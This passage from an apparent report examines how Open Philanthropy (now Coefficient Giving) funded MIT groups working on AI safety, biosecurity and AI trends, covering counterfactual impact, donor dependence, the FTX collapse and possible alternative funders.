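Trained people are the hardest kind of capacity to count, because none of the groups publishes how many people it trained with this money or how many took each kind of job. Doctoral students are supposed to leave, as Tan Zhi-Xuan did to start a lab in Singapore. It's harder to say what the funder gained when Madry and his former student Hadi Salman joined OpenAI, where Madry worked only briefly on catastrophic risks.

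Some of the tools will last better than others. The AI Risk Repository will go out of date unless somebody keeps adding to it. SecureDNA is a working system with about 64,000 lines of code, by Cairn Wiki's count, but its usefulness depends on the share of orders it checks, and it doesn't publish how many companies have adopted it. SecureBio's virology test will lose its value once every new model scores near the top. The estimates of algorithmic progress stop at 2023, so the numbers will probably go out of date soonest, though other researchers can reuse the methods.

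Measured by new organisations, Esvelt's group looks more productive than FutureTech, but the advantage shrinks once Open Philanthropy's separate funding for SecureBio is counted. The group received $6.4 million, less than a third of FutureTech's $20.3 million, and two independent organisations grew out of its work. One of them was SecureBio, whose growth Open Philanthropy funded with another $9.4 million, bringing the total to $15.8 million. SecureBio is also evidence against counting departures from MIT as waste, because a nonprofit suits its monitoring work better than a university lab does.

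Madry's grant is the hardest to link to a separate product, since no new tool or organisation clearly came from it. Hadfield-Menell's group is a similar case, though its known funding is smaller. The group's most useful results for safety are warnings and methods that other laboratories can use without hiring anyone from MIT.

### What would have happened without it

A donor adds less than the face value of an award if someone else would have funded the work. If the National Science Foundation (NSF) would have given Madry $1 million in place of Open Philanthropy's $1.43 million, the award added only $430,000 to research in his lab. It would also have left the NSF with $1 million for another lab, which may have worked on something unrelated to safety.

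Madry's case probably comes close to this, because federal agencies were already supporting his lab. Hadfield-Menell had other backers too, but if he got an equal share of the 2022 round, the $600,000 or more may have let him take on students sooner in his young group.

SecureDNA also had several private donors. Longterm Wiki's *Biosecurity Organizations* identifies very little money for SecureBio from outside effective altruism, though its list is incomplete, since SecureBio has at least one outside contract. With only its other donors, the screening project might have gone ahead more slowly. The early-detection project would have had trouble finding $2.65 million elsewhere in 2022, before it had results to show.

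FutureTech seems to have existed before Open Philanthropy's first award, and other funders have supplied roughly a fifth of its money. Without Open Philanthropy, Thompson would most likely have run a group about a fifth of the size, working on the economics of computing. He would have gone on studying when automation pays, since an MIT partnership with IBM funded the main study of that question. The AI Risk Repository is the project least likely to have existed, because Coefficient Giving paid for it and a broad catalogue of other people's work is an unattractive project for an academic seeking grants.

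It is harder to judge how much the research on algorithmic progress depended on MIT. Epoch (now Epoch AI) could probably have done the main study without MIT, but the follow-up experiments by Gundlach and colleagues depended on FutureTech. Someone would probably have questioned the earlier estimate eventually, though it's much less certain that they would have trained the models needed to break it down.

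MIT AI Alignment also began about a year before its grant. The grant provided an office and a budget, and without it the students would presumably have kept meeting in ordinary classrooms. Specter's teaching is more likely to have started because of the funder's call for new courses, and $255,000 may have been enough to establish the course with Esvelt.

Open Philanthropy mostly enlarged work that researchers or students had already begun. This mattered because a group five times as large can attempt projects that a small one can't. But since the work was already under way, the full $29.2 million is a poor estimate of what the donor added.

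### Individual professors or a central institute

MIT appears to have no central institute for catastrophic risk, so Open Philanthropy funded individual professors and a research scientist in different parts of the university, each with a separate budget. This let it start quickly and benefit from the respect other scientists already had for these researchers. It could also choose Esvelt for biology and Madry for robustness without asking either to join a new department.

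The disadvantage is that a professor's group has no obvious successor. When Madry went to OpenAI, there was no wider programme to hire another robustness researcher for what remained of the plan. When Esvelt's early-detection project outgrew his lab, the natural next step was a nonprofit across the street. An institute with its own director and permanent staff might have replaced Madry and housed Esvelt's project.

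MIT can run research on that scale. Its Lincoln Laboratory, an off-campus national security research centre, brought in $1.476 billion in fiscal 2025, more than all sponsored research on campus. But the federal government funds Lincoln Laboratory, and no donor has offered comparable funding for catastrophic-risk research.

If MIT had invested the full $29.2 million as a permanent fund and paid out 5 percent a year, an institute would have had about $1.5 million annually, enough for nine researchers at the campus average. That is less than half of what the awards provided each year, but the income would have continued indefinitely, and staff could have planned beyond the next grant.

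A funder that expects powerful AI within a few years has little reason to make that trade. Coefficient Giving now argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is "worth more than" money in two years. It is also willing to create institutions. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also gave the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved the grant 12 days after their first conversation.

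The same has happened in research on AI trends. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated FutureTech's pilot grant in 2020, was one of two staff members behind a three-year, $68 million renewal grant to the nonprofit Epoch AI. That averages almost $23 million a year, more than FutureTech received from its four awards combined. Epoch AI plans to use the money to roughly triple its capacity and add programmes on the economics of AI, which FutureTech already studies.

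## What dependence the money created

A research group depends on a donor to the extent that it would shrink or change its questions if the donor left. This is only partly determined by the donor's share of the budget. If two labs lost a donor who provided the same share of their budgets, one might have other funders willing to replace the money, while the other might have to dismiss most of its staff.

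### Budgets, replacements, questions and jobs

It helps to separate four kinds of dependence:

- Budget share is the part of a group's yearly spending that one donor supplies.
- Difficulty of replacement is how hard it would be to get the same money elsewhere.
- Influence on questions is how far the group's choice of research follows the donor's interests.
- Reliance on soft money is how many people would lose their jobs when an award ended.

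If a donor who supplies a share *s* of a group's budget withdraws, and other funders replace a fraction *r* of that money, the group's budget shrinks by *s* × (1 − *r*). A lab that gets 80 percent of its budget from one donor and can replace a quarter of that money would shrink by 60 percent, while a lab that gets 30 percent from one donor and can replace none of it would shrink by 30 percent.

None of the MIT groups publishes a yearly budget, so most of these ratings are rough judgements.

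| Group | Budget share | Difficulty of replacement | Influence on questions | Reliance on soft money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureTech | High, up to four fifths of its money so far; yearly budget not public | High | Moderate | High |
| Esvelt's group | Probably high until 2025, lower now; budget not public | High in 2022, lower now | Moderate | High for staff; Esvelt has tenure |
| Madry's lab, 2021–24 | Probably low; budget not public | Low | Low | Moderate |
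| Algorithmic Alignment Group | Unknown; neither its main award nor its budget is public | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| MIT AI Alignment | Probably very high; budget not public | High | Moderate | Low, as a student club |
| Specter's courses | Unknown; budget not public | Low | Moderate | Low |

FutureTech is the most exposed, because few funders make awards as large as its $13.3 million grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder's technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025 through more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000. FutureTech would need about 17 grants of that size to match its 2022 grant. Neil Thompson is a research scientist, so the lab also lacks the security of a professor's permanent post.

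Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT depended heavily on Open Philanthropy while it was building the early-detection project. Much of that dependence ended at MIT when the staff moved to SecureBio, which now has to raise the money for their salaries and relies heavily on the same donor.

MIT AI Alignment and Michael Specter's courses are less exposed, since both could carry on in a simpler form without further grants.

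### How a donor can steer research without giving instructions

There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy told an MIT group what to conclude. A donor can still affect which questions researchers ask, starting with the call for proposals.

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. It marked eight as favourites and advised applicants with a choice of topics to avoid three others. It admitted that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and said it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its own worries, chiefly that an AI system could develop goals nobody gave it.

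Two of the three areas the funder discouraged were conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It was still interested in both, but set a high bar. That may be sensible, since such proposals are hard to judge. But conceptual research is also where someone would be most likely to question the funder's account of the danger.

A funder's preference for certain topics can change a field even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose 100 labs apply for grants, half of them working on favoured topics. If the funder accepts 20 percent of the favoured proposals and 5 percent of the others, it funds ten labs working on favoured topics and two or three others. About 80 percent of the funded labs then work on favoured topics, and they can hire students who will later apply for their own grants.

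Researchers can also influence the funder. One of the favoured areas included latent adversarial training, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group had already worked on, so the funder may have been following the research there rather than directing it.

Renewals give a donor another kind of influence. Esvelt's group received nine or ten awards in about five years, including a gift and money that went through BERI, and Open Philanthropy recommended the largest before the previous grant had run out. A researcher halfway through a two-year grant knows who will read the next application and may hesitate to start a project that this reader would find uninteresting.

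Small awards add to the number of these decisions, but a lab loses much less if a $100,000 award ends than FutureTech did when its four-year grant ran out.

Some of the people who assess proposals at Coefficient Giving have worked in AI safety themselves. Two programme officers on its technical safety team are Jake Mendel, who came from the safety organisation Apollo Research, and Max Nadeau, who had done research on robustness and on how models work internally. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, advertises a fellowship with the team. Fellows may help investigate grants, write parts of future calls, and approach researchers to interest them in neglected topics. Experience in the field helps a funder spot weak proposals, but it also means that assessors and applicants may have learned from the same papers and hold similar views about what counts as progress.

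Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, recognises part of this problem. In his letter he warned against fitting grantees into the funder's plan "almost like subcontractors". He argued that a funder that simply supports whatever is cost-effective tends to stay open to what grantees know. But he also wants his staff to take more responsibility for whole problems and to help create organisations where none exist. That could make Coefficient Giving more effective and would probably increase its influence over research.

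The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sets an explicit condition on its fellows' later jobs, which a student can at least read and refuse. The effect of a funder's preferences on which colleagues get hired is harder to notice or refuse.

### The argument that concentrated funding narrows the field

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) is the best-known criticism of how researchers study existential risk. Someone could accept some parts of its argument without the rest.

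"Democratising Risk" begins with the claim that what it calls the "techno-utopian approach" dominates existential-risk research. This approach defines an existential risk as a threat to a vast amount of future value, which includes more than human extinction. It relies on three assumptions: that the best action is the one that produces the most good (utilitarianism), that technology should greatly extend human abilities (transhumanism), and that the far future deserves great weight (longtermism).

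Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that most people don't share these values, although researchers in the field often speak for humanity. They call this undemocratic, partly because the approach suits the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk.

A few very rich people have funded much of the catastrophic-risk research. Cremer and Kemp calculated that, up to December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given over $37 million for work on global catastrophic risks, $99 million for biosecurity and $196 million for risks from AI, though they noted that not all of the AI money concerned existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Cremer worked, had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, as well as money from Elon Musk.

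Cremer and Kemp conclude that relying on one approach is risky and that the field should diversify. They also say the field often mixes risk assessment with ethics, and they want researchers to separate the question of how a catastrophe could happen from the questions of whether extinction would be bad and what kind of society is worth having. A specialist in flood risk could then contribute without adopting a theory about the value of people who may live in a million years.

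The MIT cases fit Cremer and Kemp's argument about money better than their argument about ideas. By the end of 2021, MIT's groups had received a little over $4 million, about 1 percent of the $332 million that Cremer and Kemp counted. Most of the research that followed doesn't depend on techno-utopian assumptions. Detecting a new virus in sewage is useful to anyone who could catch it, and a bakery decides whether to automate a task for reasons unrelated to humanity's distant future. The funder's longtermist concerns may explain why it paid for this work, but they don't make the results less useful to people who reject those concerns.

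More donors would not necessarily bring more variety if they recruited from the same community. FLI and Open Philanthropy did so in 2022, when they picked five of the same doctoral students.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues examine how such a community forms. They argue that effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several groups of people together. They identify four activities that develop these ideas and pass them on: online community-building (including career advice and forums), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They distinguish this community from researchers who study the well-documented harms of present-day AI.

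The worry is that forecasting, training and research can reinforce one another. A forecast of rapid progress might persuade students to enter the field, the students might write papers about the dangers, and donors might treat those papers as a reason to fund more forecasts and training. Each person may be doing careful work, but few have a reason to ask whether the original forecast was right.

MIT has most of the parts of this loop. MIT AI Alignment introduces students to the subject, FutureTech studies AI trends, and the technical labs publish research, though none of the known awards to MIT paid for a prize competition. But one of the strongest challenges to FutureTech's work on algorithmic progress came from within FutureTech, in a follow-up study by Gundlach and colleagues that Open Philanthropy helped fund. Members of the community could therefore correct each other's numbers, although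 they still agreed that the speed of AI progress was important to measure.

The 2023 dispute over chatbots and pandemics is better evidence for the critics, because so few people who cited the MIT exercise asked for a control group.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about AI may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks by building their own intellectual world outside universities. If so, a grant to an MIT lab is a partial remedy, because it puts the research near economists, biologists and computer scientists who have no connection to the donor.

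### Tenure, peer review and open records

Esvelt received tenure in July 2026, after Open Philanthropy had made all its known awards to his group, and Thompson's position does not carry tenure. These facts weaken the defenders' most familiar reply, that universities already protect researchers from donors because a tenured professor can publish an unwelcome result, lose a grant and keep their job. Even a tenured professor needs money for staff, so losing a grant can end a project without threatening its leader's job.

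Peer review guards against poor methods, since reviewers can ask for a control group or reject a conclusion that the data don't support. It can't do much about research that nobody proposed, and in a small field the reviewers may share a funder with the authors.

Public grant records also help. Cremer and Kemp calculated their totals from Open Philanthropy's database, and the funder's critics in the chatbot dispute used its records too. But grantees sometimes have a say in the wording. On its page about Esvelt's 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy notes that MIT Media Lab staff reviewed the text before publication. Such review is a reasonable way to catch errors, but it makes the page a poor place to look for disagreements between donor and lab.

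The strongest reply is that hardly anyone else was funding this work, so in 2015 the alternative to a single donor was often no donor at all. Coefficient Giving says that when it began funding AI safety over a decade ago, very few philanthropists were taking the subject seriously. It therefore funded training and early research centres, and gave them a lot of freedom to explore.

This reply is stronger for early detection at MIT than for Aleksander Madry's lab, which already had federal money. It weakens as other funders appear, because a donor that was once the only one available then has to justify remaining the dominant one.

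### The FTX collapse

In 2022 the field briefly seemed to have a second very large donor. The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX supported, opened in February. By late June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). The fund gave over 100 outsiders budgets from which to recommend grants, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

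FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned the same day. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarised a Reuters report that some researchers at leading universities never got the money they expected, and that others were trying to repay their grants before a court could order them to.

The clearest loss at MIT was a fellowship that had not yet begun. The Media Lab had announced a Future Fellowship for students with "ambitiously benevolent projects", starting in September 2023. *Consider Applying to the Future Fellowship at MIT* (2022), by a member of Esvelt's group, put the stipend at about $45,000 a year, plus tuition, health insurance and $25,000 for research costs. That was more generous than FLI's doctoral fellowship. The post appeared on 25 October, 17 days before the bankruptcy. MIT Media Lab (2022) announced on 16 November that the fellowship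 would not go ahead.

The plan would also have given the donor a direct role in choosing fellows, because advisers to the Future Fund were to sit with Media Lab faculty on the selection committee. Fellows would have taken Esvelt and Specter's class, and Specter would have guided their practice in persuasive writing. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have had a similar role in choosing students at MIT.

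The damage was limited because FTX failed before the Media Lab had admitted any Future Fellows. Applications were not due until 1 December. If FTX had failed a year later, the lab would have had to find about $70,000 a year plus tuition for each student, or leave them without funding partway through a degree.

Two other recipients had links to MIT. The Future Fund awarded $42,600 to Andi Peng, an MIT doctoral student, for salary and computing costs for alignment research. It also awarded $1.2 million to SecureBio to hire several key staff. Neither MIT nor the fund seems to have published how much of the money recipients received, or whether anyone returned it.

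SecureBio and Peng both soon had money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy dates its earlier support for SecureBio to November 2022, the month FTX went bankrupt, and that support was probably the award of $1.4 million over three years. Peng reported an Open Philanthropy fellowship three months later. Grants take weeks to investigate, so Open Philanthropy may have started investigating SecureBio's before FTX failed, and neither award was necessarily a replacement for FTX money. Still, both recipients had briefly had a second large donor, and they came to rely more on Open Philanthropy after losing it.

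Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, saw the same thing happen across the field. He wrote in a discussion under *An update from Good Ventures* on the Effective Altruism Forum that FTX's arrival had felt like the beginning of a wider group of donors. He said he became "quite fixated" on finding others after FTX collapsed.

### When Good Ventures changed its mind

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller causes, which together made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving. It said that working on so many subjects had stretched its leaders too thin, and that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

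The donor approves nearly all the grants that staff recommend, but staff have little reason to recommend work they know the donor won't fund. The high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that funding for a whole subject is safe, and grantees can't assume that a good relationship with a programme officer is enough to protect it.

Commenters on the forum said the subjects affected included wild animals, farmed invertebrates and digital minds (the possible moral status of AI systems). No MIT group covered here worked mainly on any of these, and none appears to have lost a grant.

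Rethink Priorities, an established research organisation outside MIT, could quickly replace only part of the funding it lost from Good Ventures. According to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, another donor, The Navigation Fund, promised to support its work on insects through 2026, but some of its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding months after the announcement.

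Berger later wrote that Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds. A lab that had dismissed its specialists after the 2024 decision would have had to recruit them again.

In the forum discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone, also complained that Open Philanthropy had helped keep funding concentrated. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, which he hoped would bring in more donors. He said that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund this work and had discouraged him from doing it. Another commenter answered that the programmes mainly helped Jaan Tallinn, who was already willing to give, so he was the natural person to pay for them. Habryka replied that Lightspeed was meant to attract donors beyond Tallinn.

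Moskovitz said he was sorry if the staff had dissuaded Habryka. He also accepted that being the sole funder caused problems of its own, and that his decisions had unintentionally produced a "chilling effect". This is unusually direct evidence from a donor that people may change what they do because of his views, without being told to.

Coefficient Giving has since raised more money from other donors, who supplied roughly a fifth of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025. Cari Tuna welcomed the change in a conversation that Stanford PACS (2026) published. She and Moskovitz plan to give away nearly all their wealth in their lifetimes, so grantees will eventually need other donors.

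If Coefficient Giving had more donors, an MIT lab would depend less on one family's fortune, but it might depend just as much on one organisation's judgement. If twelve donors pay into a fund and the same staff choose all the grants, a lab those staff reject gets nothing from any of the donors. Coefficient Giving also lets donors choose from a selection of possible grants, especially where it thinks a field needs more independent funders. This does more to reduce labs' dependence on its judgement, although its staff still draw up the selection.

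### What could replace the money in 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute already supports an MIT economist, Stephen Morris, through its Alignment Project. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant to a team that includes Morris and Dirk Bergemann of Yale. They use mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives affect behaviour, to ask how people could control advanced AI. For example, a developer can build an AI system that deliberately forgets something, which isn't possible with a human employee, and this may offer new ways to influence the system's behaviour.

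The project received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate below 7.5 percent. Its total budget is £27 million, so the first 60 teams could receive at most £450,000 each on average, and more rounds are due. A grant of that size could pay for a few researchers at a lab the size of FutureTech, but not its whole staff.

Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the full proposals, which gives researchers some distance from the donors. Researchers need that distance because OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute. AI companies benefit from research that makes their products reliable, but they have less reason to pay for research that might justify limits on training, such as FutureTech's estimates of how well controls on computing power would work.

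Schmidt Sciences helps pay for the Alignment Project and has its own programme on AI safety. Hadfield-Menell already has one of its fellowships, so it is a realistic alternative funder for him. But Eric Schmidt made his fortune at Google, so this donor is also connected to a company that safety researchers study.

Federal agencies could replace more of the money for robustness research than for the other subjects. DARPA and the US Air Force supported Madry's lab partly because armed forces need systems that an enemy can't easily fool. But federally funded research at MIT has fallen, and some projects, such as SecureDNA, avoid government money to stay neutral.

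The largest new source of funding may be people who have become rich from AI. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported an estimate that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give about $37 billion annually, over 18 times what Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026. The estimate depends on share prices and on how much people donate.

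Smith expects Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for this money. He calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives, though Berger told him it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But if Anthropic's employees become major donors, an MIT lab with a Coefficient grant could depend indirectly on the company's value. A study that led to strict regulation might then reduce the wealth that funded it.

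MIT AI Alignment has the fewest alternative funders. Coefficient Giving offers funding for student groups, events and training on AI risk and makes most decisions within three months, according to *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*. The group can therefore seek a renewal fairly easily, but it would still depend on the same donor. FLI is less likely to provide replacement funding while its fellowships are on hold.

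### How a lab or university could limit the risk

A lab could refuse to take more than half its money from one donor. Under that rule, FutureTech, with about $5 million from other sources, could have accepted only $5 million from Open Philanthropy, for a total of $10 million instead of $25 million. Such a limit makes more sense for an established lab than for one trying to grow.

A lab loses less money at once when its grants end in different years. FutureTech's 2022 grant supplied about 82 percent of the $4 million a year that the lab was getting from two overlapping grants, and all of it ended together. If four equal grants ending in different years had supplied that 82 percent, the lab would have lost about a fifth of the $4 million each time one ended. But four grants would also have meant four renewals, and so more occasions to worry about what the donor wanted.

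A reserve gives people time to find other work. Six months at FutureTech's former rate of spending would cost about $2 million, over half of the gift it received in 2025. A gift suits a reserve because it has no spending deadline. A lab could also tell new staff when their funding ends and ask the donor for a year's notice before it withdraws support.

A department could protect the choice of research questions by keeping donors and their advisers off committees that select students. The Future Fellowship would not have kept them off. The department could also set aside a small part of each large award for someone outside the donor's circle to test the lab's main claims. Two percent of a $3 million grant would be $60,000, enough for a modest replication or a careful review.

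MIT could publish the share of each lab's yearly spending that comes from its largest donor, without revealing salaries or contract details. Readers could then judge each lab's independence, and the university would know which labs were likely to need help. It could pool some money to carry those labs through a funding gap. Such a fund works best when only a few labs lose a donor in the same year, so it would be hard to start now because federal cuts are affecting many labs at once.
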